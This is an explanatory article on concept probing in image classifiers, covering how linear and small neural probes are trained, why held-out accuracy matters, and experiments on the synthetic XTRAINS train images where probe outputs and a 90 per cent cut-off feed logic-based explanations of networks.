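# Detecting named concepts in image networks with small probes, and using an accuracy cut-off to decide which probes to trust

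## What a concept probe is and how it is trained

A concept probe is a small classifier that predicts, from the internal values of an already trained neural network, whether a human-named property is present in the network's input. *On the Performance of Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) introduces the method with the example of a network trained only to identify the species of birds in photographs. Since a yellow belly helps to tell some species apart, the network's internal values may contain usable information about whether a bird has one, and a probe can test whether they do.

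Probes are appealing partly because they do not require retraining the network, and the person doing the probing can choose the concepts. If a probe for yellow bellies is right on 97 of 100 new photographs, then its input values carry information about yellow bellies in a form that a small classifier can use. The accuracy figure does not show whether the network itself uses that information to name the species.

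### Layers and activations

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each (for red, green and blue), so an image of 152 by 152 pixels contains 69,312 numbers. An image network passes these through a sequence of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new set. The last set is the network's output, for example one score per bird species. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons, and a unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. Most units multiply each input by a weight, add up the products, add a constant called the bias, and apply a fixed non-linear function to the total. This function is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations differ from image to image.

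The early layers of many image networks are convolutional. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch, such as three by three positions, and the layer applies the same weights to every patch across the image. One set of these weights, called a filter, might give a high value wherever there is a vertical edge, so sliding it over the image produces a map of vertical edges. A layer has many filters and outputs one map, called a channel, for each, so its activations form an array with a height, a width and a number of channels. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the last convolutional block outputs a 7 by 7 by 2,048 array, or 100,352 activations in total.

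A fully connected layer drops this geometry. Each of its units has a separate weight for every activation in the previous layer, so one unit can combine values from opposite corners of the picture. Fully connected layers usually come at the end of the network. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained three networks to recognise types of drawn trains. Each has convolutional layers, then fully connected layers, then a single output unit. Their probes took as input all the activations entering the fully connected part and all those produced within it, which came to 10,480 numbers per image in one of the networks. A probe needs its input as a flat list, so anyone probing a convolutional block writes out its height × width × channels values in a row.

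### The procedure

Papers call the network under study the original, main or probed network. Here, $f$ denotes this network, $u$ a chosen set of its units, and $f_u(x)$ the list of activations at those units when the input is image $x$. The probe is a function $g$ that takes $f_u(x)$ and outputs $c$, the presence or absence of the concept.

1. Choose a concept, such as "yellow belly visible", and the units to probe, such as the output of the convolutional part.
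2. Collect images and label each one 1 (concept present) or 0 (absent), with equal numbers of both.
3. Run every image through the probed network, leaving its weights frozen, and record the activations at the chosen units. From here on the probe's training data are lists of activations paired with labels; the probe never receives the pixels.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the activations.
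5. Take fresh labelled images that had no part in the training, run them through the network and then the probe, and count the share of correct answers. This share is the held-out accuracy.

The second step, labelling the images, alone defines what "yellow belly" means to the probe, which is whatever separates the images labelled 1 from those labelled 0. The species labels used to train the network are of no direct help, and each further concept needs its own labels, which is why de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues call labelled data the major cost of concept probing.

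For the trains, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained each probe on 800 images, used another 200 for validation, and tested it on 1,000 others. During training, the software repeatedly checks the probe on the validation images and stops after 15 passes in a row without improvement, which is called early stopping. Because the validation images influence when training ends, the reported accuracy comes from the test images alone. The researchers repeated each experiment 20 times with different balanced samples and averaged the results.

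### The classifier

The smallest probe is a single neuron. Given activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ it computes

$$p = \sigma(w_1 a_1 + \dots + w_n a_n + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The weights $w_i$ and the bias $b$ belong to the probe and are separate from the probed network. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $p$ can serve as the probability that the concept is present. The probe classifies the concept as present if $p$ is above 0.5. Because $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, this is the same as comparing the weighted sum with a threshold. A probe of this kind is called a linear probe.

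Training means adjusting the weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. The usual choice here is binary cross-entropy. For an image with label $t$ (1 or 0) it is

$$L = -\left[\, t \ln p + (1-t)\ln(1-p) \,\right],$$

averaged over the training images. Only one of the two terms is ever active. If the concept is present the loss is $-\ln p$, which is near zero when $p$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0.

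For example, suppose a probe takes two activations as input, and its current weights are $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$, with bias $b = -1$. If an image produces activations of 1.5 and 0.5, the weighted sum plus the bias is $2 \times 1.5 - 1 \times 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$. Since $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, the probe predicts that the concept is present. The loss is $-\ln 0.82 \approx 0.20$ if the label is 1 and $-\ln 0.18 \approx 1.70$ if the label is 0.

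A training step then shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. For this loss and this kind of neuron, the slope with respect to $w_i$ is $(p - t)\,a_i$. With label 1 and a step size of 0.1, $w_1$ rises from 2 to about 2.03, $w_2$ from −1 to about −0.99 and $b$ from −1 to about −0.98. The same image would now give $p \approx 0.83$. Training repeats this over all the images many times. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used Adam, a standard refinement that adapts the step size for each weight separately. For a single neuron the loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

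The larger version puts one or two layers of units between the activations and the final neuron. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried a network of three layers with 10, 5 and 1 units:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 a + b_1), \qquad h' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h + b_2), \qquad p = \sigma(w_3 \cdot h' + b_3).$$

Here $W_1$ contains the ten sets of weights in the first layer and $W_2$ the five sets in the second. The loss is the same as before. With 10,480 activations as input, the single neuron has 10,481 adjustable numbers and the three-layer version has 104,871, nearly all of them in the first layer. The 2025 study by de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used one hidden layer of 10 units for its neural-network probe. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite use the term "mapping network" for any probe that is itself a small neural network, including the single neuron. A hidden layer lets a probe detect combinations that no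 weighted sum can express, such as "exactly one of these two activations is high", but researchers disagree about whether a probe should be able to do this.

### Where the method came from

The word "probe" in this sense goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a linear classifier to every layer of an image network and trained each one to predict the network's own target classes, the digits or object types it was already learning to recognise. With $D$ classes instead of two, the single neuron becomes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the layer's activations and softmax turns $D$ weighted sums into $D$ probabilities that add up to 1. Alain and Bengio let no signal flow back from the probes into the network, and they compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

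Each layer works only on what the previous layer passes on, so no layer can contain more information about the image than the raw pixels do. Alain and Bengio nevertheless found that probes on deeper layers predicted the classes better. They explain that the network rearranges information into a form that a linear classifier can use. On this account, a linear probe measures how well a flat boundary separates the classes. They illustrated the difference between containing information and making it usable with a picture of a lion beside the same file printed as rows of computer code. Both contain the same information, but a person who needs to recognise the lion and run away can use only the picture.

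Alain and Bengio pointed out that the labels could be of any other kind. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained probes on concepts that the user defines by example. For "striped", the user gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The boundary between the two sets is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a straight line. Kim and colleagues gave the name "concept activation vector" to the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. Its components are the probe's weights. In the worked example above, the boundary is the line $2a_1 - a_2 = 1$ and the concept activation vector points along $(2, -1)$. Linear probes have since become common on language models too. *LPASS* (2025) describes how researchers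 typically place one after each layer to predict something simple, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

### Why only fresh images count

A probe's accuracy on the images that trained it can be worthless as evidence. The reason is a counting result from the 1960s. Take $p$ points in a space of $N$ dimensions and label each one 1 or 0 in any way at all, which allows $2^p$ labellings. For how many of these does some hyperplane through the origin put all the 1s on one side and all the 0s on the other? Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding points one at a time. Call the number $C(p, N)$. When a new point arrives, each separable labelling of the old points extends in at least one way. It extends in two ways exactly when a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a tiny nudge then puts the point on either side.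 Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(p, N-1)$ such cases, and

$$C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1), \quad\text{which gives}\quad C(p, N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \binom{p-1}{k}.$$

A probe's bias allows its hyperplane to lie away from the origin and counts as one extra dimension, so a probe on two activations has $N = 3$. For three points in the plane, $C(3,3) = 8$, so the probe can produce all eight possible labellings. For four points, it can produce 14 of the 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it can't produce are those that put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other.

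When $p$ is no larger than $N$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so $C(p, N) = 2^p$ and every labelling is separable. A linear probe with 10,480 activations has $N = 10{,}481$, so with 800 training images its weights can be set to reproduce any labels on those images, including labels from a coin toss. Half of all labellings become impossible to fit only at about 21,000 images, in line with the capacity of two patterns per adjustable weight that Cover (1964) derived in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*.

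The theorem requires the points to be in general position. For 800 images, this means that no image's list of activations is a weighted sum of the others' lists (with a constant 1 added to each list for the bias). Real activations can violate this condition. No probe can fit two copies of one photograph with opposite labels, and units that are always zero add no dimensions. Early stopping may also end the training before the probe reaches a perfect fit. But 10,480 is about thirteen times 800, which leaves a lot of slack.

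Cover also asked what a perfect fit implies about the next point. When there are more dimensions than training points, it implies nothing, because some of the hyperplanes that get every training label right put the new point on one side and some put it on the other. But Cover's calculation assumes random labels and explicitly excludes points that cluster by category. A concept is worth finding in a network precisely when its images do cluster, so that a boundary separating the 800 training images also separates images that weren't used in training. Distinguishing this case from memorised noise requires testing the probe on new images, because training accuracy can be perfect in both cases. Kim and colleagues raised the same problem when they noted that even a randomly chosen set of images yields a concept activation vector. Alain and Bengio, working with layers of a few million activations,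 warned that measurements from an overfitted probe are meaningless, and they reduced the input by taking a random subset of the activations or by pooling each channel into one number.

### Chance level and the cut-off

A probe's accuracy is easy to interpret when equal numbers of images have and lack the concept. On such a balanced set, a useless probe that outputs "present" for a share $q$ of images, regardless of what they contain, is right on a share $q$ of the images with the concept and $1 - q$ of those without it. Its accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)$, which is one half for every $q$, so chance is 50 per cent. On an unbalanced set, a useless probe can score well above 50 per cent. If only one photograph in twenty shows a yellow belly, a probe that always outputs "absent" scores 95 per cent.

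Some researchers fix an accuracy cut-off, α, and treat a concept as reliably encoded in the probed network if its probe's held-out accuracy exceeds α. They drop all other concepts from further analysis. *Looking Inside the Black-Box* (Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), which builds logical theories of a network's behaviour from probe outputs, sets α at 90 per cent, according to a review by Fulde (2023).

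## Experiments on synthetic train images with known concepts

Nobody can list every property that identifies a bird species in a photograph, so it is hard to say which concepts a network trained to classify birds should have learned. Synthetic images avoid this problem because the person who writes the drawing program also writes the rules that define each class. *Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite, 2020) presents XTRAINS, a set of 500,000 synthetic train images.

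### The images and their rules

Each image measures 152 by 152 pixels and shows a locomotive with one to four wagons in front of a fragment of a photograph. The drawings are based on a set of trains that Larson and Michalski used in 1977 in research on learning rules from examples. A program generates the images, choosing features at random from options that include six wall shapes, five roof shapes, four wheel sizes, eight cargo shapes and a tilt of up to 30 degrees. It makes a third of the wagons long (34 pixels instead of 24) and gives half of the trains three or more wagons. It also adds noise by leaving out up to 10 per cent of a train's pixels.

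The program records what it draws, so every image comes with 39 yes-or-no labels and 8 numeric ones, all free of human annotation errors. Some labels record a drawing choice, such as the number of wagons, while others are logically inferred from an ontology, a set of concepts with axioms that state how they relate.

The ontology starts from three kinds of wagon. A passenger car contains at least one circle, a freight wagon contains only figures other than circles, and an empty wagon contains nothing. No wagon can be of two kinds. Any wagon with two walls on each side also counts as reinforced. The ontology uses these parts to describe eight kinds of train:

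| Kind of train | What makes a train one of this kind |
|---|---|
| War train | a reinforced wagon and a passenger car |
| Empty train | empty wagons only |
| Passenger train | a long passenger car, or at least two passenger cars |
| Long train | at least two long wagons, or at least three wagons of any length |
| Freight train | at least two freight wagons |
| Long freight train | both a long train and a freight train |
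| Rural train | an empty wagon, at least one passenger car or freight wagon, and no long wagon |
| Mixed train | a freight wagon, a passenger car and an empty wagon |

Type A comprises the war trains and the empty trains, type B the passenger trains and the long freight trains, and type C the rural trains and the mixed trains. In the notation of description logic, the family of formal languages that the ontology uses, the second of these definitions reads

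$$\text{TypeB} \equiv \text{PassengerTrain} \sqcup \text{LongFreightTrain}.$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ means "or", $\sqcap$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". The expression $\exists\text{has.LongWagon}$ describes a train with at least one long wagon.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained one convolutional network for each type, called network A, B and C here. Each learned from 25,000 images, half of them showing its type, and reached about 99 per cent accuracy on 10,000 others. The types were the only training labels. Network B, for example, never received a label for "freight train" or "long wagon", so any information about them in its activations comes from learning to recognise type B in the images.

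### Which concepts the probes could find

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expected probes to do well on concepts that are relevant to the network's task and badly on the rest. To test this, they needed to define relevance without referring to probe results. Informally, they call a concept $C_1$ relevant to a concept $C_2$ if, in some circumstances, learning $C_1$ lets one infer $C_2$.

For the formal version, let $T$ be the general axioms of the ontology and let $A$ be a list of basic facts about a particular case, or denials of such facts. The symbol $\models$ means "logically entails", and $\bot$ stands for a contradiction. Then $C_1$ is relevant to $C_2$ if some list $A$ exists for which all of the following hold for a train $x$:

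$$(T, A) \not\models C_2(x), \qquad (T, A \cup \{C_1(x)\}) \models C_2(x), \qquad (T, A \cup \{C_1(x)\}) \not\models \bot.$$

For example, suppose $A$ contains only the fact that $x$ is a long train. This doesn't settle whether $x$ is of type B, but adding that $x$ is a freight train does, because long freight trains are of type B. The last condition is needed because contradictory facts entail everything. Without it, $A$ could contain "$x$ is not $C_1$", and adding "$x$ is $C_1$" would let us infer nearly any concept.

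A concept is relevant to a network if it is relevant to the concept that the network's output stands for. Read literally, this definition makes open roofs relevant to network C. If a train has a passenger car and a freight wagon, neither with an open roof, and is neither a passenger train nor a freight train, then learning that it has an open-roofed wagon shows that it has another wagon. That wagon must be empty, since a second passenger car would make it a passenger train and a second freight wagon would make it a freight train. The train is therefore mixed, and so type C. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite class open roofs as non-relevant to all three networks, which fits the ordinary sense of the word, since no description of a train type mentions roofs.

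They then trained probes for 11 concepts on each of the three networks, with the 800 training, 200 validation and 1,000 test images described earlier. The concepts were seven of the eight kinds of train in the table (all except long freight trains) and four properties: having a freight wagon, a long wagon, a reinforced wagon or a wagon with an open roof. Relevant concepts typically gave the most accurate probes and non-relevant concepts the least accurate. These are the four relevant concepts with the highest accuracy for each network:

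| Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|
| has a reinforced wagon: 99.5% | has a freight wagon: 96.8% | rural train: 98.2% |
| empty train: 99.4% | long train: 96.7% | has a long wagon: 98.1% |
| war train: 97.2% | freight train: 95.2% | mixed train: 94.8% |
| has a freight wagon: 93.7% | passenger train: 94.9% | has a freight wagon: 94.6% |

These twelve are a selection of the best, so they overstate how well a typical relevant concept does. The comparison between networks is more informative. Probes for reinforced wagons did better on network A, whose task involves them, than on the other two, and probes for rural trains did better on network C. All three networks learned from the same kind of drawing, so if the probes had only picked up what was in the picture, regardless of the network's task, the results should have been similar across networks. Differences in architecture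 may account for part of any single gap, but they are unlikely to favour the relevant concepts each time. The probes for open roofs failed on all three networks, although the roofs are clearly visible in the pictures.

Having a long wagon is relevant to type B, but the probe for it on network B did comparatively badly. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to redundancy. In the ontology, a long wagon matters to type B only because it can help make a train a long train or a passenger train, and the network already encodes both. Once it does, its later layers don't need to encode the long wagon separately. A low probe score on late activations is therefore weak evidence that the network didn't use the concept earlier.

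The opposite happened on network C, where the probe for "long train" was accurate even though the researchers class the concept as non-relevant. They attribute this to a bias in the dataset, since most type C trains are long. Part of the bias follows from the rules. A mixed train needs a freight wagon, a passenger car and an empty wagon, and no wagon can be of two kinds, so every mixed train has at least three wagons and counts as long. Network C could therefore learn to use length as a hint even though the description of a mixed train doesn't mention it. The probe's accuracy alone would not show whether a concept is part of the description or only a hint.

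### Justifying a single answer

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite wanted accurate probes to build explanations from. Their probes needed fewer labelled images than convolutional networks trained on the pixels, and covering parts of an image mostly changed the probes' outputs where one would expect. The next step was to combine these outputs with the ontology to justify the network's answer on a particular image.

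A justification is a set of facts and axioms that entails the network's output and from which nothing can be removed without breaking the inference. In their example, network B correctly classifies an image $i_1$ as type B. From the ontology alone, it follows only that the train is a passenger train or a long freight train. Three probes then give

$$\neg\text{PassengerTrain}(i_1), \quad \text{LongTrain}(i_1), \quad \text{FreightTrain}(i_1).$$

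The second and third facts, with the axiom that a long freight train is a long train and a freight train, imply that $i_1$ is a long freight train. The axiom for type B then implies that $i_1$ is of type B. The fact that it is not a passenger train is not part of the justification because the inference doesn't need it. In words, the image is of type B because it shows a long freight train.

One output can have several justifications, and some may rest on probe errors. A type A train, for instance, can be a war train or an empty train, never both. If the probes for both concepts respond, an automated reasoner finds two justifications, and one of them must be wrong. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite generated justifications for 1,000 images of each type, using probes whose inputs a search procedure had cut down to a small share of the activations. They counted a justification as correct if the probes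 were right about every concept in it:

| Network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The method produced at least one true justification for nearly all images. It fails to produce one when the probes miss too much or when the relevant concept has no probe. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expect more failures outside a controlled setting, including probe outputs that contradict each other, and suggest resolving these contradictions with known methods for revising inconsistent beliefs.

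"Correct" in this table means true of the train, whether or not the network reached its answer that way. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite call the justifications plausible accounts of how the network might have arrived at its output, and compare them to the reasons people construct when asked to explain a choice they have already made. They also compare an ontology to a coordinate system. A person who grasps a geometric fact without knowing any coordinates can learn to describe it in Cartesian or polar ones, and both descriptions are meaningful although neither mirrors the original thought.

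The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes this work and warns that, because the probe is trained separately from the network, the network may not use the features the probe relies on, and the probe may have found only a correlation between activations and concept. The justifications have a further weakness, which is that their logical part comes entirely from an ontology that somebody wrote in advance. If two networks give the same answer and their probes give the same outputs, they receive the same justification even if they work in quite different ways.

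### Learning a theory of the network

*Looking Inside the Black-Box*, the 2022 paper that introduced the 90 per cent rule, starts without any ontology. Ferreira and colleagues trained probes as before, but had a program work out the logical rules from the network's behaviour. Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, a talk on both studies, present the results, and Fulde gives the details of the procedure:

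1. Train a single-layer probe for each of the 11 concepts, on a balanced set of 800 labelled images, and measure its accuracy.
2. Drop every concept whose probe falls short of α = 90 per cent.
3. Run 3,000 images through the network and the remaining probes. Each probe output becomes a fact, such as "image 17 shows a long train". These facts form the background knowledge.
4. Sort the same images by the network's own answers. Those that network B classifies as type B are the positive examples, and the others are the negative ones.
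5. Search for a set of rules that separates the positive examples from the negative ones, given the background knowledge.

If $BK$ is the background knowledge and $H$ the set of rules, the goal for network B is

$$BK \cup H \models \text{TypeB}(x) \ \text{ for every positive example } x,$$
$$BK \cup H \not\models \text{TypeB}(x) \ \text{ for every negative example } x.$$

The researchers used DL-Learner, a program that searches for formulas in description logic, with a search method that favours short formulas. The 3,000 images need no human labels, because the examples come from the network's outputs and the facts come from the probes. The examples include the network's mistakes, so if network B misclassifies some rural trains as type B, a good theory of the network should make the same error.

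The accuracy cut-off limits how many false facts the learner receives. A probe with exactly 90 per cent accuracy would produce about 300 false facts out of 3,000, assuming it is as accurate on those images as on the ones used to test it. A probe at chance level would produce about 1,500 false facts, and the learner cannot distinguish them from true ones by itself.

Fulde gives 800 training and 1,000 test images for each probe but does not say which set the 90 per cent cut-off applies to. Ferreira and colleagues most likely applied it to the test images, since the only probe accuracy Fulde describes is on those. A probe would then need 900 correct answers on 1,000 images it was not trained on. A cut-off on the training images would have been nearly meaningless, because a linear probe can fit them so easily.

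The researchers repeated the whole procedure 20 times. The theories that came out most often were

$$\text{TypeA} \equiv \text{WarTrain} \sqcup \text{EmptyTrain},$$
$$\text{TypeB} \equiv (\text{FreightTrain} \sqcap \text{LongTrain}) \sqcup (\text{PassengerTrain} \sqcap \neg\text{EmptyTrain}),$$
$$\text{TypeC} \equiv \text{MixedTrain} \sqcup \text{RuralTrain}.$$

For types A and C, the learner recovered the definitions in the ontology without being given them. The formula for type B has an extra clause, "and not an empty train", which should exclude nothing because every passenger train in the dataset contains a circle and so is not empty. But the learner worked with probe outputs, which contain errors. If the passenger-train probe sometimes responds to an empty train, the clause removes those false positives. In that case, part of the theory describes the probes, although it appears to describe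 the network. The theories used only three of the eleven concepts on average, so the learner also discarded unnecessary concepts.

### How well the theories fit

Ferreira and colleagues measured fidelity in two ways. $F_{\text{Main}}$ is the share of inputs on which the theory, applied to the probe outputs, matches the network's answer. $F_{\text{XTrains}}$ is the share on which the theory, applied to the true concept labels, matches the true train type. The second measure tests only whether the theory's rules are right about trains, since it uses neither the network nor the probes once the theory exists.

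The researchers computed both measures for the eleven concepts, and again for two other sets at different levels of detail. The train-level set contains six kinds of train: empty, long freight, mixed, passenger, rural and war trains. The wagon-level set describes the parts instead. Its ten concepts are having an empty wagon, a freight wagon, a long wagon, a passenger car, a long passenger car or a reinforced wagon, having at least two freight wagons, long wagons or passenger cars, and having at least three wagons in all. Each of the ten had its own probe, and the learner treated each as a unit with no internal structure. The table gives averages over 20 runs, with their spread:

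| Concepts | Measure | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original eleven | $F_{\text{Main}}$ | 99.72 ± 0.18% | 98.71 ± 0.31% | 99.33 ± 0.32% |
| | $F_{\text{XTrains}}$ | 99.92 ± 0.35% | 99.83 ± 0.76% | 99.52 ± 1.52% |
| Train level | $F_{\text{Main}}$ | 99.76 ± 0.19% | 98.82 ± 0.39% | 99.46 ± 0.20% |
| | $F_{\text{XTrains}}$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wagon level | $F_{\text{Main}}$ | 94.55 ± 10.14% | 97.50 ± 0.52% | 98.16 ± 0.36% |
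| | $F_{\text{XTrains}}$ | 94.44 ± 11.12% | 96.73 ± 1.18% | 99.02 ± 0.56% |

With the train-level concepts the task is easy, since each type is simply one kind of train or another, and the learner found the exact definitions. The wagon-level concepts demand longer formulas. For type A it found

$$(\exists\text{has.PassengerCar} \sqcup \neg\exists\text{has.FreightWagon}) \sqcap (\exists\text{has.ReinforcedCar} \sqcup \neg\exists\text{has.PassengerCar}).$$

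The formula covers two cases. If the train has a passenger car, the first bracket is satisfied and the second requires a reinforced wagon, so the train is a war train. If it has no passenger car, the second bracket is satisfied and the first rules out freight wagons. Only empty wagons are left, so the train is an empty train. The formula therefore agrees with the rule for type A on every train in the dataset. Fulde reports that it is not strictly logically equivalent to the ontology's definition. One reason is that the ontology allows a locomotive with no wagons, which the formula would count as type A. Fidelity averaged about 94 per cent over the 20 runs, with a spread of more than ten points, which suggests that a few runs produced much worse theories than this one.

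The wagon-level theory of type B is incomplete. It requires a long passenger car, or at least three wagons of which at least two carry freight, so it excludes a train with two short passenger cars, which is also of type B.

These high numbers are weaker evidence about the networks than they look. Each network is right about 99 per cent of the time, so any correct theory of trains will agree with it on about 99 per cent of images, however the network works internally. An $F_{\text{Main}}$ of 99.72 per cent means that the probes and the rules together reproduce the network's answers. The abstract of the 2022 paper also claims evidence that the theories are faithful to the representations learned by the networks, which agreement on the answers can't establish by itself.

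The learner cannot find a well-fitting theory from just any set of concepts. Ferreira and colleagues drew 20 random sets of five concepts from the ontology, trained probes for them on each network and induced theories as before. The average $F_{\text{Main}}$ fell to 72.6 per cent and the average $F_{\text{XTrains}}$ to 71.9 per cent. Leite and colleagues also show one insufficient set in detail. It contained "long freight train", having a long wagon, having a passenger car, having at least two passenger cars and having at least three wagons. None of these concerns reinforced wagons, and a train with a single freight wagon can match an empty train on all five. For type A, the learner produced a theory on which every train is of type A, which agrees with network A on 50.16 per cent of images. The same set still gave 92.53 per cent on network B and 76.78 per cent on network C. Low fidelity can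 thus show that a list of concepts is incomplete, but not which concepts are missing.

Another experiment varied the quality of the probes by training them on between 50 and 1,200 images, while keeping the original eleven concepts and the 3,000 images for induction. Fidelity ($F_{\text{Main}}$) rose with the average accuracy of the probes, with a linear correlation of 0.82. Average accuracy therefore accounts statistically for about two thirds of the variation in fidelity (0.82² ≈ 0.67).

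Inaccurate probes can damage a theory by putting false facts into the background knowledge, or by failing the cut-off, which leaves out a concept the theory needs. Fulde notes that the 90 per cent cut-off still applied in this experiment, so the correlation mixes the two effects. The correlation supports the general idea that better probes make for better theories. But the researchers varied the training data and kept α fixed, so the result gives no reason to prefer 90 per cent to 85 or 95.

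Fulde draws a pessimistic conclusion from the same correlation. The relevant features in XTRAINS are few and almost discrete, so they are easy to separate and the probe accuracies are unrealistically high. If good theories depend on accurate probes, and probes are less accurate on real photographs, it is doubtful that practical networks would yield comparable theories. Fulde considers a test on a common benchmark of natural images essential. The objection is fair, but it concerns how far the method generalizes and does not undermine the result on the trains.

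### Fifty networks and four traffic signals

In the experiments on train types, the network's answers nearly match the true rules, so it is hard to tell whether a learned theory describes the network or only the trains. A learner given the true concept labels instead of the probes' outputs would probably produce much the same formulas. Ferreira and colleagues built a dataset in which this substitution would fail.

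The researchers added four traffic signals to the train images, at the top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right. A signal counts as on if it contains any symbol. They arranged the images so that at least one top signal is on exactly when at least one bottom signal is on. They then trained 50 networks to output the concept "On", which is present if any of the four signals is on, and each network reached at least 90 per cent accuracy. A network can fit the training labels equally well by looking only at the top of the image, only at the bottom, or at both.

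In the first version of the experiment, the researchers gave the learner the network's answers together with the true labels for the four signals. For all 50 networks it produced the same theory:

$$\text{On} \equiv \text{BottomLeftOn} \sqcup \text{BottomRightOn}.$$

The corresponding formula for the top signals fits the labels equally well, because both formulas are true of the same images. DL-Learner is deterministic, as Fulde points out, so it breaks the tie the same way every time. The uniform result comes from the learner's search order and is not evidence of which signals a given network depends on.

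In the second version, the facts about the signals came from probes on each network, and this time the theories differed between networks. The learner defined "On" by the two top signals for 11 of the 50 networks, by the two bottom signals for 21, and by other combinations for the remaining 18.

The probes matter here because some of them fail. If a network has learned to use only the bottom signals, its activations carry good information about those signals, so the probes for them are accurate. The activations also carry some indirect information about the top signals, because a bottom signal is on only if some top signal is on, but not about which one is on. A probe for the top-left signal will therefore do best by predicting "on" whenever anything is on.

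To illustrate how accurate such a probe would be, suppose that half of the images have no signal on and the rest are split evenly between top left only, top right only and both, regardless of the bottom signals. The probe is then right on every image with the top-left signal on. It is wrong on a quarter of the images with the top-left signal off, because those have the top-right signal on. Its accuracy on a balanced test set is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 87.5$ per cent.

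This score is far above chance but just below the 90 per cent cut-off. If both top probes output "on" whenever anything is on, the theory "top left or top right" matches the network's output on every image the network gets right, even though this network doesn't use the top of the image. Excluding the two concepts prevents the learner from choosing that theory. With other proportions, the same uninformative probe could score above the cut-off and pass.

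This experiment provides the strongest support for probing each network separately. Fifty reasonably accurate networks, trained for the same task on the same kind of data, yielded different theories when the facts came from their own activations. Analyzing the dataset alone would have produced one theory for all fifty, and judging by the probe results, that theory would have been wrong for more than half of them. A probe result for one network is therefore poor evidence about another, even if the two differ only in their training runs.

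Fulde reads the percentages as a count of which signals the networks learned to use, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A theory that uses the top signals shows that the top probes gave the learner the better facts, but a network can carry information about a signal without relying on it. Some of the variety may also come from the probes. In the experiments on train types, the theory changed between runs even though the three networks stayed the same. The most frequent theory for network A was equivalent to the ontology's definition and would score 100 per cent on $F_{\text{XTrains}}$, but the average over 20 runs was 99.92. Retraining the probes several times on each of the 50 networks would show how much of the split comes from the networks. Because the traffic signals are artificial, one could also test directly which ones a network relies on by turning off the top signals, leaving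 the bottom ones on, and checking whether its answer changes.

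## What passing an accuracy cut-off does and does not guarantee

The rule used on the trains keeps a concept if its probe classifies at least 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. It drops the concept at 899, although nothing in the network changes between those two scores. A pass is a statistical decision, and simple arithmetic shows most of the ways it can go wrong.

### How much information a pass implies

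Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 90 per cent, meaning the share it would get right on an endless supply of images like the test images. The activations must then contain some information about the concept, and information theory gives a minimum. It measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a yes-or-no matter with probability $q$ is

$$h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q),$$

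which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Let $C$ be the concept label, $A$ the activations, $\hat C$ the probe's answer, and $E$ a variable that is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. The probe errs with probability $e$. If $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ for someone who knows $Y$, then

$$H(C \mid A) \;\le\; H(C \mid \hat C) \;=\; H(E \mid \hat C) \;\le\; H(E) \;=\; h(e).$$

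The first step holds because the probe computes $\hat C$ from $A$, so knowing only $\hat C$ cannot leave less uncertainty about the label than knowing $A$. The equality holds because, given the probe's answer, learning whether it is wrong is equivalent to learning the label. The last inequality holds because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average. The result is Fano's inequality for a label with two values.

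A concept present in half the examples has 1 bit of uncertainty. If a probe's error rate is 0.1, at most $h(0.1) \approx 0.47$ bits remain once its output is known, where $h$ is the binary entropy. The activations therefore contain at least $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits of information about the concept.

Two networks can have the same probe accuracy but carry different amounts of information about a concept. Suppose the concept appears in half the images and the probe on each network is 90 per cent accurate. If the first network's activations are equally uncertain evidence for every image, they carry 0.53 bits of information about whether the concept is present. The second network's activations might instead settle the question for 80 per cent of images and contain no information about the rest. Its probe would be right on all of the first group and half of the second, which also gives 90 per cent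 accuracy, but the activations would carry 0.8 bits.

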